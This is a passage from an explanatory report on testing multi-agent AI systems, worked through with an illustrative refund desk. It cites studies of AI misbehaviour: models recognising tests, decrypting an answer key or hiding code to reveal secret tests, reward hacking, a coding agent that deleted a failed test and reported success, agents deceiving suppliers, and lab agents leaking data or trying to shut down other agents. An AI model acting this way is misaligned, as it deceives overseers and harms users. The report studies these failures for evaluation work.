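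*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest for systems of agents that maintain industrial equipment. Entrants saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the entries on 11 hidden scenarios about other types of equipment. The contest had two tracks, one for planning and one for carrying out a plan.

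| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The average execution score hardly moved, but the ranking of the entries changed completely. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two others rose from 45.5 to 63.6. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden ones. Thirteen entries are too few to support that conclusion, since the data also fit a true correlation of up to about 0.5, and the score changes amount to only two or three scenarios out of 11. Still, anyone who picked the public leader would have got one of the weaker systems on unfamiliar equipment.

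### Injecting faults

Some conditions are too rare to collect, so engineers create them. Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, such as a lost message, and recording what the system does. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that does this for messages between agents, tool calls and model calls. Bhardwaj suggests other disturbances, such as removing a tool, reordering the tools listed in the prompt and making a tool's description misleading.

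The largest experiment on messages so far is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Whether anyone would have noticed at the time depended on the type of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
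| The content is corrupted | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives instead of the new one | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The finished evidence arrives too late or never | 0% |

Software can detect a missing message because it leaves an agent waiting, but if only part of a message is missing, the next agent continues working. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found something similar in single agents, which often passed on altered information without detecting the change. At the refund desk, the engineers should therefore delete single fields and sentences from the case record, as well as whole messages.

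The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. When a worker's evidence reached the deciding agent only through a verifier, 3.3% of runs succeeded under faults. Success rose to 53.0% when the evidence also went directly to that agent. The experiment somewhat exaggerates this benefit, because the faults never affected the direct path. In a separate test of protection methods, recovery failed when the same fault reached every path.

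Being able to look something up again also helped. On one set of administrative tasks, some runs with a single path lost a table partway through the work. With one model, this happened in 110 runs. The agents later fetched another table in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The refund desk has a single path from the customer's email to the payment. Giving the policy checker the original email would add a second path but also expose the checker to text from strangers. A safer option is a short program that copies the order number and attachment count from the email into the case record, where the checker can compare them with what the email reader wrote.

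### Requiring a response within a set number of steps

A fault need not ruin a run if the system notices it and responds in time. Paduraru and colleagues call this containment and write it as a rule:

for every t: Fault_t → there is a t′ in [t, t + w] with Detect_t′, and a t″ in [t′, t′ + w′] with Mitigate_t″

To contain a fault, the system must detect it within w steps, act on it within another w′ steps (for instance by retrying or passing the case to a human), and produce a final result that satisfies the system's contracts. The containment rate is the share of injected faults that the system contains.

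Suppose w is 3 and w′ is 5, and the engineers delete the amount from the case record at step 6. The policy checker notices at step 8 and has the email reader reread the email at step 10, so the desk has contained the fault. But if the payments agent had sent the money at step 7, the desk would have met both time limits and still paid on a faulty record. The shop should also require detection before the next payment or email, since the desk cannot take either back.

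### Searching for the cheapest disturbance

Engineers who inject one fault at a time will miss failures that need two. Paduraru and colleagues treat the problem as a search for the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract:

δ* = argmin cost(δ), subject to Fail(τ(x, δ, Π)) = 1

- x is the task, such as the cracked-kettle email.
- δ is a schedule of disturbances, which says what to change at each step.
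- Π is the policy that the action gate applies.
- τ(x, δ, Π) is the resulting trace, and Fail equals 1 if it breaks any trace contract.

The cost measures how far the disturbance departs from normal conditions:

cost(δ) = Σ (c_tok · |Δtokens| + c_hook · n + c_mag · η), summed over the steps

Here |Δtokens| is the number of tokens changed in any text, n is the number of forced faults, such as time-outs, and η is the size of any change to a tool's reply. The three c values are weights that the engineers choose. A budget B caps the weighted total. Without this cap, the search could switch off every service and report that the desk had stopped.

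For the refund desk, the engineers might count each token as 0.1 and each forced fault as 2, and limit the total to 10. These figures and the results below are illustrative. The contract is the one that requires progress at least once every 20 steps.

| Disturbance | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra tokens give a second order number | 1 | The checker looks up both orders and finds the kettle |
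| The order database times out once | 2 | The checker tries again |
| Both together | 3 | The checker asks the reader which order is right, the reader tells it to look in the database, and they repeat this until the alarm sounds |
| The database times out five times | 10 | The checker keeps retrying until the alarm sounds |

The smallest change in conditions that makes the system fail has a size of 3, and it combines two changes that are each harmless alone. The engineers could fix this failure by having the coordinator pass a case to a human when two agents have asked each other the same question twice.

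A low penalty shows that a disturbance is likely only if the penalty is based on how often the disturbance happens. If the engineers know a disturbance's probability p, they can set its penalty to −log p. Adding the penalties of independent disturbances is then equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so the failure with the lowest total penalty is the most probable. If one customer in 100 gives two order numbers and one lookup in 50 times out, both happen in one request in 5,000, or about four times a year for a shop with 20,000 requests a year.

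The search can try disturbances at random, mutate the ones that came closest to breaking a contract, or use a trained adversary that picks each disturbance after seeing how the desk responded to the last. With the trained adversary, Paduraru and colleagues subtract points for disturbances whose effects vary between replays. This yields failures that engineers can reproduce, but steers the search away from faults that appear in two runs out of ten. The shop may prefer to keep those faults and record how often they occur.

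Paduraru and colleagues also propose plotting R(B), the share of tasks that the system completes under the worst disturbance found within budget B. The true R(B) may be lower, because a non-exhaustive search can miss worse disturbances. The curve is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of the desk under the same search than for guaranteeing the performance of either.

### Mapping what has been tried

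A search looks for the weakest point. Engineers also need to know which conditions they have never tested at all. Coverage-driven verification, which engineers developed for chips and now use for autonomous vehicles, keeps a record of this. *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, a post from the blog of the chief technology officer of the vehicle-testing company Foretellix, proposes it for training and testing language models. The steps carry over to the refund desk:

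1. List the dimensions along which conditions vary, such as who writes the email, and the values each can take.
2. Combine values into buckets, usually two dimensions at a time.
3. Run tests in each bucket, choosing everything else at random.
4. Record how many runs each bucket has had and how many failed.
5. When a run fails, vary its details to see how wide the problem is, and split the bucket if necessary.

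Testing usually starts with pairs of shifts because the number of full combinations grows too quickly to test them all. If each of the seven sources of shift has three values, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 656,100 runs. Thirteen dimensions with three values each would give about 1.6 million combinations.

Pairwise selection needs far fewer, because each test covers many pairs at once. Four dimensions with three values have 81 combinations, but these nine tests include every pair of values exactly once:

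| Who writes | Payment service | Order database | Checker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Normal | Normal | Current |
| Customer | Slow | Renamed field | Another developer's |
| Customer | Down | Old data | Newer version |
| Relative | Normal | Renamed field | Newer version |
| Relative | Slow | Old data | Current |
| Relative | Down | Normal | Another developer's |
| Customer's agent | Normal | Old data | Another developer's |
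| Customer's agent | Slow | Normal | Newer version |
| Customer's agent | Down | Renamed field | Current |

The number of tests saved grows with the number of dimensions. With 13 dimensions of three values each, fifteen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different dimensions. The engineers still have to repeat each test.

Pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine. The nine tests above include 36 of the 108 possible triples, so they have a one-in-three chance of including any given triple. For dimensions that could combine to cause a wrong payment, the engineers should test every triple.

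The record matters as much as the selection. A bucket with no failures and no runs is untested, and the engineers should count it as residual risk. Suppose the tested buckets cover 97% of expected requests, with a failure rate of at most 1%, and the other 3% fall in untested buckets. In the worst case, all of those fail, and the overall rate is

0.97 × 1% + 3% = 4%

Most of that bound comes from the untested conditions. The calculation also depends on how often each bucket will occur, which the shop has to estimate from past emails.

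*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to read a multi-agent application's source code and list the behaviours it allows. The tool then changes inputs and agent settings at random, and keeps the changes that produce new behaviour. On 16 applications, it covered 96.9% of the listed interactions between agents, compared with 87.4% for other tools, and found 56 previously unknown failures. In one application, an agent had to make a video and then end the job, but a setting stopped any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the job never ended. A language model wrote the list of interactions, so an interaction missing from it would not lower the 96.9% figure.

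Coverage is less useful for assessing attacks. A bucket for hostile emails might show one failure in 1,000 runs, but an attacker who finds the email that works will send it every time. For that bucket, the shop should look at the worst result, however rare it is.

### Whether a chosen shift is still unfamiliar

One objection to all of this is that once the engineers have written "payment service slow" on a map, they will tune the desk for it, and it will no longer be a condition the system was not built for. The shift that hurts the shop may be one that nobody listed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites earlier arguments that many out-of-distribution tests probe too little, and instead measures how users' prompts change after release.

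The objection is right about fault injection and coverage maps, which show how the desk copes with foreseen conditions. No calculation turns that into a failure rate for unforeseen ones. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* replies in part that the map is finite even though the possible scenarios are not. Engineers can therefore check a repair on new random scenarios from the same bucket as the case that prompted it. This shows whether the repair works beyond that case, but not whether the map is missing a dimension.

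Held-out tests work better because the conditions only have to be unknown to the people tuning the desk, so someone else can choose them. If that person picks the hidden kinds of request at random from a larger list, the results apply to the rest of the list. But with only four hidden kinds, a desk that handles them all well could still fail on up to 53% of kinds, by the same 95% bound as for clean runs in the sandbox. With 14 hidden kinds the bound is 19%, and getting it down to 5% takes about 60.

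Failures are more informative than passes. If the desk regularly gets even one hidden kind of request wrong, the claim that it can handle anything customers send is false. If it does much worse on hidden kinds than on familiar ones, that also suggests the engineers have tuned it too closely to their own examples. Results from other kinds of work are a poor substitute for this test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

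Once someone uses the results of a hidden test to change a prompt, the test is no longer hidden and the shop needs a new one. Staff outside the project can base the new test on complaints at other shops, much as vehicle testers get ideas from public accident records.

The desk also doesn't have to solve every unfamiliar case. It handles a request about a bundle acceptably if the policy checker recognises that the policy doesn't cover it and refers it to a human. The engineers can therefore count both correct decisions and referrals as acceptable for each hidden kind, and report them separately. They should measure referrals on ordinary emails too, because a desk that refers everything would pass the hidden test without saving the shop any work.

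## How far simulated results predict live behaviour

A simulated pass rate predicts live results only if the test tasks occur in the same proportions as real requests, the desk does as well on each kind of request in the sandbox as it will live, and the score counts what the shop cares about. For each kind of request k, let w_k be its share of the test tasks, q_k its share of live requests, s_k the desk's simulated success rate and ℓ_k its live success rate. Then

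simulated rate − live rate = Σ (w_k − q_k) · s_k + Σ q_k · (s_k − ℓ_k)

Simulated results can mispredict live performance when the mix of test tasks differs from the mix of real requests. Suppose a system of agents handles emailed requests, and disputed claims make up half the test tasks but only a fifth of real requests. If the system handles 98% of ordinary requests and 80% of disputed claims correctly, it will score 89% on the test, but would score 94.4% on the real mix. Engineers can correct this error by counting how many past emails were disputed claims.

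The second sum is harder to estimate because nobody knows the live rates before release. The sum depends partly on who plays the customers and partly on whether the agents act differently in a test than in live use.

### Simulated customers

Many tests use a language model to simulate the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects the results by comparing 31 simulators with real people. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task, and the simulators ran on the same tasks. All the conversations used the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

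The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the tasks easier than people did. They tended to give every detail at the start, whereas a person might ask for help with a return and wait for the agent to ask which order. They were also more patient. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

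The study combines six comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 to D4 compare style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. Each is an average of scores of the form 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. GPT-4o's politeness scores 48.
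- ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, after grouping the tasks by difficulty.
- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. But the index measures resemblance, and the refund desk's engineers mainly need accurate predictions. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like people did, yet its success rates were off by 17.2 points on average. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 on the index, but its success rates were off by 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people.

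Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini behave more like a person in some ways, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes another comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which Seshadri and colleagues tested an agent with simulated customers and with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulators overstated success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

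These results are compatible because an overall average depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose simulators overstate success by 15 points on moderate tasks and understate it by 10 on hard ones. A test with 80% moderate and 20% hard tasks will overstate success by 10 points, but one with 30% moderate and 70% hard tasks will understate it by 2.5 points.

It is less clear why a simulator would make hard tasks harder. The simulator may lose track of long instructions. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest this was because the models followed instructions poorly.

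Seshadri and colleagues also found lower success rates and less accurate predictions for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, and a similar pattern for speakers of Indian English. A shop whose customers write in several varieties of English should therefore check its simulator on each of them.

### Agents that recognise a test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI all made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The agents worked on long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The result is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model that recognises it is in a test will behave well there and worse afterwards.

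The researchers then varied what they told the agent about the test. Telling it only that the test was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the experiment by the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports that the stated objective could change GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 74 points.

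A safety score therefore depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. Suppose a $320 claim arrives in the sandbox and no human is available to approve it. A policy checker may approve the claim if it treats the exercise as a test of speed, but wait if it treats it as a test of caution. The experiment shows that stating an objective can change behaviour in this way. It is weaker evidence that wrong guesses about the test's purpose explain the whole gap between tests and real use, because the real situations may also have been easier.

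*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that seems at first to disagree. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. With Fable 5.1, the same line cut the share only from 57% to 53%. From this line, a model can learn that it is being tested and may also infer that the test concerns behaviour, so the result may be another effect of the stated objective. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

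It is easier to measure how often a model recognises tests than how much that recognition affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

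Some models look for a test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answer key. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

The engineers can reduce these problems at the refund desk by keeping the expected outcomes where no agent can reach them and removing obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User. They can also run the same 200 tasks three times, once unchanged, once with a line added to the prompt stating that the exercise measures speed, and once with a line stating that it measures care. If the share of correct decisions hardly changes, a wrong guess about the test's purpose probably matters little. If it changes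 by 20 points, the unchanged score is a poor forecast of live behaviour. Even a steady score leaves some doubt, because a model may react differently when it infers the purpose of a test than when the prompt states it.

### How the errors combine

Caban argues that evaluation errors multiply across three layers: the choice of tasks, the simulation and the judgement of results. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of valid information that survive each layer, then

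V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Losing 30%, 20% and 25% leaves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem.

The evidence for separate errors in the first two layers is good. A review cited in the paper found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 agent benchmarks, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one of them. The refund desk's test could have the same flaw, because a desk that never acts leaves the database correct whenever the right answer is to refuse. Testing a desk that does nothing would show whether it does. For the simulation layer, Caban relies on results from Seshadri and colleagues.

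The third layer has less evidence to support it. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. This shows that researchers often don't check their judges, but an unchecked judge may still be accurate. Caban could not calculate V₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, so the formula has never produced a measured total.

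Some direct evidence comes from the 451 people, who also said whether the agent had completed their task. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, they considered 70.6% successful. Of those it scored as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. Customers can also misjudge whether the agent did the task correctly. They may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, or not yet know that their payment went to the wrong order.

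The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a result. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers the higher figure outside the range in which its test is reliable.

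Errors also build up within a run if a language model imitates the desk's services. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state of simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 82% of 20-step runs would have no errors. A copy of the payment service written in ordinary code avoids this problem.

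However, multiplying losses doesn't give the error in a pass rate, because errors can run in opposite directions. Suppose the desk would handle 90% of live requests acceptably, and lenient simulated customers raise this to 94%. The judge from the earlier example, which wrongly fails 3% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones, would then report

0.94 × 97% + 0.06 × 10% = 91.8%

The reported figure is close to the live rate only by luck. If the engineers replaced the judge with a perfect one, the test would report 94%, which is further from the live rate. They therefore need to check the whole chain against real people as well as repair each part.

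### Calibrating against a small sample of people

Calibration means comparing simulated results with real ones on the same tasks and using the difference to correct the other simulated results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard ones.

At the refund desk, the engineers might run 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 disputed claims with simulated customers. They then pick 100 of each at random and ask people from outside the project to play those customers, including any follow-up emails. The same oracle judges every run. The figures are illustrative:

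| | Ordinary requests | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live requests | 80% | 20% |
| Success with simulated customers, all 1,000 tasks | 96% | 62% |
| Success with simulated customers, the 100 repeated tasks | 97% | 60% |
| Success with people, the same 100 tasks | 90% | 66% |
| Correction | −7 points | +6 points |
| Corrected success rate | 89% | 68% |

Weighted by the share of live requests, the simulated rate is 89.2%. The corrected rate is

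0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 68% = 84.8%

The two kinds of request need separate corrections. Across all 200 repeated tasks, the desk succeeded 157 times with simulated customers and 156 times with people, so a single correction would be only half a percentage point and would hide a 7-point error on the requests that make up most of the shop's work.

The uncertainty depends on how often the two sets of results disagree. If the desk succeeds only with the simulator on a share b of the n repeated tasks, and only with people on a share c, the standard error of the correction is

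√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose b is 9% and c is 2% for ordinary requests, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. For disputed claims, suppose b is 12% and c is 18%, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The 95% range for the corrected rate is then about 5.5 points either way, or roughly 79% to 90%.

The 200 conversations with people would have given 85.2%, plus or minus 5.1 points, on their own. The 2,000 simulated runs add no precision in this example because the desk often fails on different tasks with the simulator than with people. They would help if the desk more often failed on the same tasks with both.

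Calibration is more useful when the desk changes, because after editing a prompt the engineers can rerun the simulation and apply the old corrections without recruiting 200 people again. But this assumes the edit affects simulated and real customers in the same way. A prompt that makes the desk ask three more questions may raise its score with patient simulators but drive real customers to give up. After such a change, the engineers need at least a few new conversations with people.

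A small sample also cannot show how often rare harms occur. Even 200 conversations without a leaked address would be consistent with up to 300 leaks a year. People playing customers have no money at stake, so they may give up sooner or argue less than real customers would.

### Replaying real requests

Replay starts from what real customers wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses it to forecast a new model's misbehaviour:

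1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare the rates.

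The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and a standard test built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. During replay, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

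For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model, although it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. Replay also greatly underestimated one form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that returned different results. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

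The shop can replay past emails through the desk, but it has to restore the records as they were when each email arrived. If the order database already shows the refund that an employee later paid, the policy checker will refuse a valid claim. Follow-up messages are harder to replay. If an employee once asked a customer for a photo and the desk instead asks her for the order number, the recorded reply does not answer the desk's question, so someone has to play the customer from that point on.

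OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply per conversation. In early trials, regenerating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but those trials used mostly ordinary chats. The result may not apply to a refund, where four agents take many steps and one changed step alters what the others see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the forecasts to the company's internal coding agents, which rely much more on tools.

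Comparing forecasts with live results is the only remedy that tests the prediction itself. The engineers should write down an expected failure rate for each contract before any live trial, and should not change how they measure failure afterwards. They should also compare their forecast with a simple guess, such as the error rate of the staff who handle refunds now. If the guess is just as accurate, they have learned little about the rate from the simulation, though it may still have exposed faults worth repairing.

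Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide mistakes the judge makes both times. If the judge misses false statements to customers, the forecast and the observed rate will both be too low, and they may still match. People therefore need to read a sample of live cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be an email confirming a refund that isn't in the ledger.

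### Other people's agents

Neither the study with 451 people nor the one by Seshadri and colleagues included customers who sent an agent in their place, so the studies' corrections don't apply when a shopper's AI assistant argues for a refund. The engineers can simulate such an assistant, but they would need records from real ones to know whether the simulated one is too easy or too hard to deal with.

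Simulations show that such agents can behave badly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models ran simulated vending-machine businesses and competed in four games. They did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Each model was trying to make as much money as possible from simulated suppliers, so the results identify tricks to test for but do not show how often a real customer's assistant would use them.

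The shop would find it especially useful to know how much the desk's success rate differs between simulated and real outside agents, broken down by the agent's developer, and how quickly those agents change their tactics after the desk changes its own.

Running 200 cases with four shopping assistants still samples only four assistants, just as repeated runs of the same email sample only one email, and a fifth assistant may behave quite differently. Failures would also come in groups. If 30% of the shop's customers used the same assistant, an update to it could change the desk's results on 30% of requests at once, and any calibration based on the old version would no longer apply.

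## Trials in live conditions

Only real requests can show whether the sandbox forecast was right, so the engineers expose the refund desk to customers in stages. Each stage gives the agents more power and needs its own limit on the harm they can do. The desk's figures are again illustrative.

| | Shadow running | A small share of cases | Supervised pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the desk does | Works on copies of real emails while staff handle the customers | Handles 5% of requests from start to finish | Handles every request for eight weeks, with staff approving each payment |
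| Entry condition | No unexplained breach of a contract in the sandbox, and a written forecast for each contract | Staff have reviewed every disagreement from the shadow run, and the stop switch works | No serious breach in the previous stage, and enough staff to take over |
| Limit on damage | The desk has no credentials for live payments or email | $50 per refund, $200 a day, and an hour's hold before money leaves | Human approval, and a daily limit on the total paid |
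| Stopping rule | Any message or payment gets out | One second payment or leaked address | The same, plus a limit on common errors |
| What it can reveal | Misread emails and wrong decisions on real requests | Customers' replies, and how the live payment service behaves | Behaviour at full volume and on large claims |

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the desk receives a copy of each email and works out what it would do, while an employee handles the real case. The desk's payments and emails go to the sandbox's copies of those services. Before starting, the engineers should try to make a live payment from the desk and confirm that it fails. As in replay, they must also give the desk the records as they stood when each email arrived.

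A two-week trial at a shop with 20,000 requests a year would cover about 770 of them. Suppose the desk and the employee disagree on 60. Employees make mistakes too, so a colleague should judge those 60 without knowing which decision came from the desk. She might find the desk wrong in 30, the employee wrong in 22 and the policy unclear in eight. Staff should also read a sample of the cases where both agreed, because both may have missed the same clause in the policy.

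Shadow running can't show how customers respond to the desk, because only the employee's questions reach them.

### Acting on a small share of cases

The shop should assign cases by order, not by email. Otherwise, if a customer writes twice about the same kettle, and the first email goes to the desk and the second to an employee, each may issue a refund.

The stop switch can cause the same error. If it halts the payments agent after the money has gone but before the receipt reaches the case record, the employee who takes over may pay again. The engineers can test for this in the sandbox by stopping the desk at every step and having someone finish the case from the ledger and the case record.

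A small share of cases is a poor test of coordination, because few cases are open at the same time. If N cases arrive at random over a period T and each takes a time d, the expected number of pairs that overlap is about

N² × d / T

Among 20,000 cases a year that take half an hour each, about 22,800 pairs overlap. If a trial desk handles 5% of those cases, only about 57 pairs overlap, a four-hundredth as many, so a fault that needs two cases open at once may never appear during the trial.

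The shop could instead give the desk every request that arrives during about eight hours a week. This is still 5% of requests, but about 1,100 pairs would overlap in a year. The hours should vary from week to week, because people who write on Monday morning may have different problems from those who write on Saturday night. Later emails about an order should go to whoever handled the first one.

### The supervised pilot and its stopping rules

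The pilot brings the desk up to full volume, about 3,000 requests in eight weeks, while a person still approves each payment. The shop should write its stopping rules before the pilot starts, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason to continue.

One serious breach, such as a second payment, is enough to stop the trial. For common errors, the shop needs to set a limit. Suppose the forecast is for mistakes in 2% of replies, and the shop decides to stop if nine of the first 200 replies contain one. The chance of stopping is only about 2% if the forecast is right, but about 85% if the true rate is 6%. Staff can stop as soon as they find the ninth mistake without causing extra false alarms, because the total for the 200 would have reached nine anyway.

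The rules should also name who can stop the desk, who can restart it, and what that person must know first.

### How supervision hides faults

If the desk makes a harmful error in a share p of cases and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, customers suffer harm in a share

p × (1 − c)

If the desk makes a harmful error in 2% of cases (p) and reviewers catch 90% of those errors (c), harm will occur in 0.2% of cases during the pilot, or 40 a year. If the shop then removes the reviewers and nothing else changes, the number will rise to 400 a year. The shop should therefore count every correction during the pilot as a failure of the desk, and record both what the desk proposed and what finally happened.

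Coordination faults are harder to count because supervision can prevent them from occurring. If an employee approves payments one at a time and takes several minutes over each, the ledger is up to date before the next payment goes out. Without the employee, two payments on one order could go out within the same second. The pilot's records would not show this fault, because the timing that causes it never arose.

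The engineers can deal with this by withdrawing supervision gradually. Near the end of the pilot, they could let the desk pay a random half of the small claims without approval, then review those claims the same day. If contract breaches are more common in that half, the approval step was masking problems. The engineers can also estimate c by adding invented faulty cases to the reviewers' queue and setting the gate to block those payments whatever the reviewer decides.

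### Two weeks in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial of agents with real email and messaging accounts. The agents had their own virtual machines and lasting memory, and shared chat servers with people and other agents. They could run any command and edit their own instructions. Four of the named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

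Several of the failures involved more than one agent. In one, a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days and began a new project that nobody had requested. They used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, so a spending limit would probably not have caught the loop. A limit on how long a conversation can last would have been a better safeguard.

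In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. Later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the chat server. The agent also sent the document to another agent without being asked. A policy document that outsiders could edit would carry the same risk at the refund desk.

Some of the single-agent failures show that live trials need checks on the final state just as much as sandbox tests do. One agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when a stranger asked for the text. Another reported that it had deleted a secret, but it had disabled its own email program and the message was still in the mailbox.

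Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they occur. The agents had far broader permissions than a refund desk needs. They resisted some attacks, but a failed attack was weak evidence of safety. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent could not see its earlier suspicions.

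People also kept the agents going by restarting scheduled tasks, which often failed to start, so the study shows little about how the agents would have run unattended. Human involvement can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Before the nine-day experiment, an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

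### Agents that run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which agents ran small shops in the company's offices with real stock and money. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius lost money. In the second, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it a newer model, better tools, a manager agent called Seymour Cash and another agent to design merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

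The manager agent's contribution is doubtful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the business lost the full price each time. The manager approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers as it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

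A contract that limited discounts would have shown a large improvement here. The refund desk's engineers should likewise measure everything the shop gives away, because a limit on refunds may lead the desk to issue more store credit.

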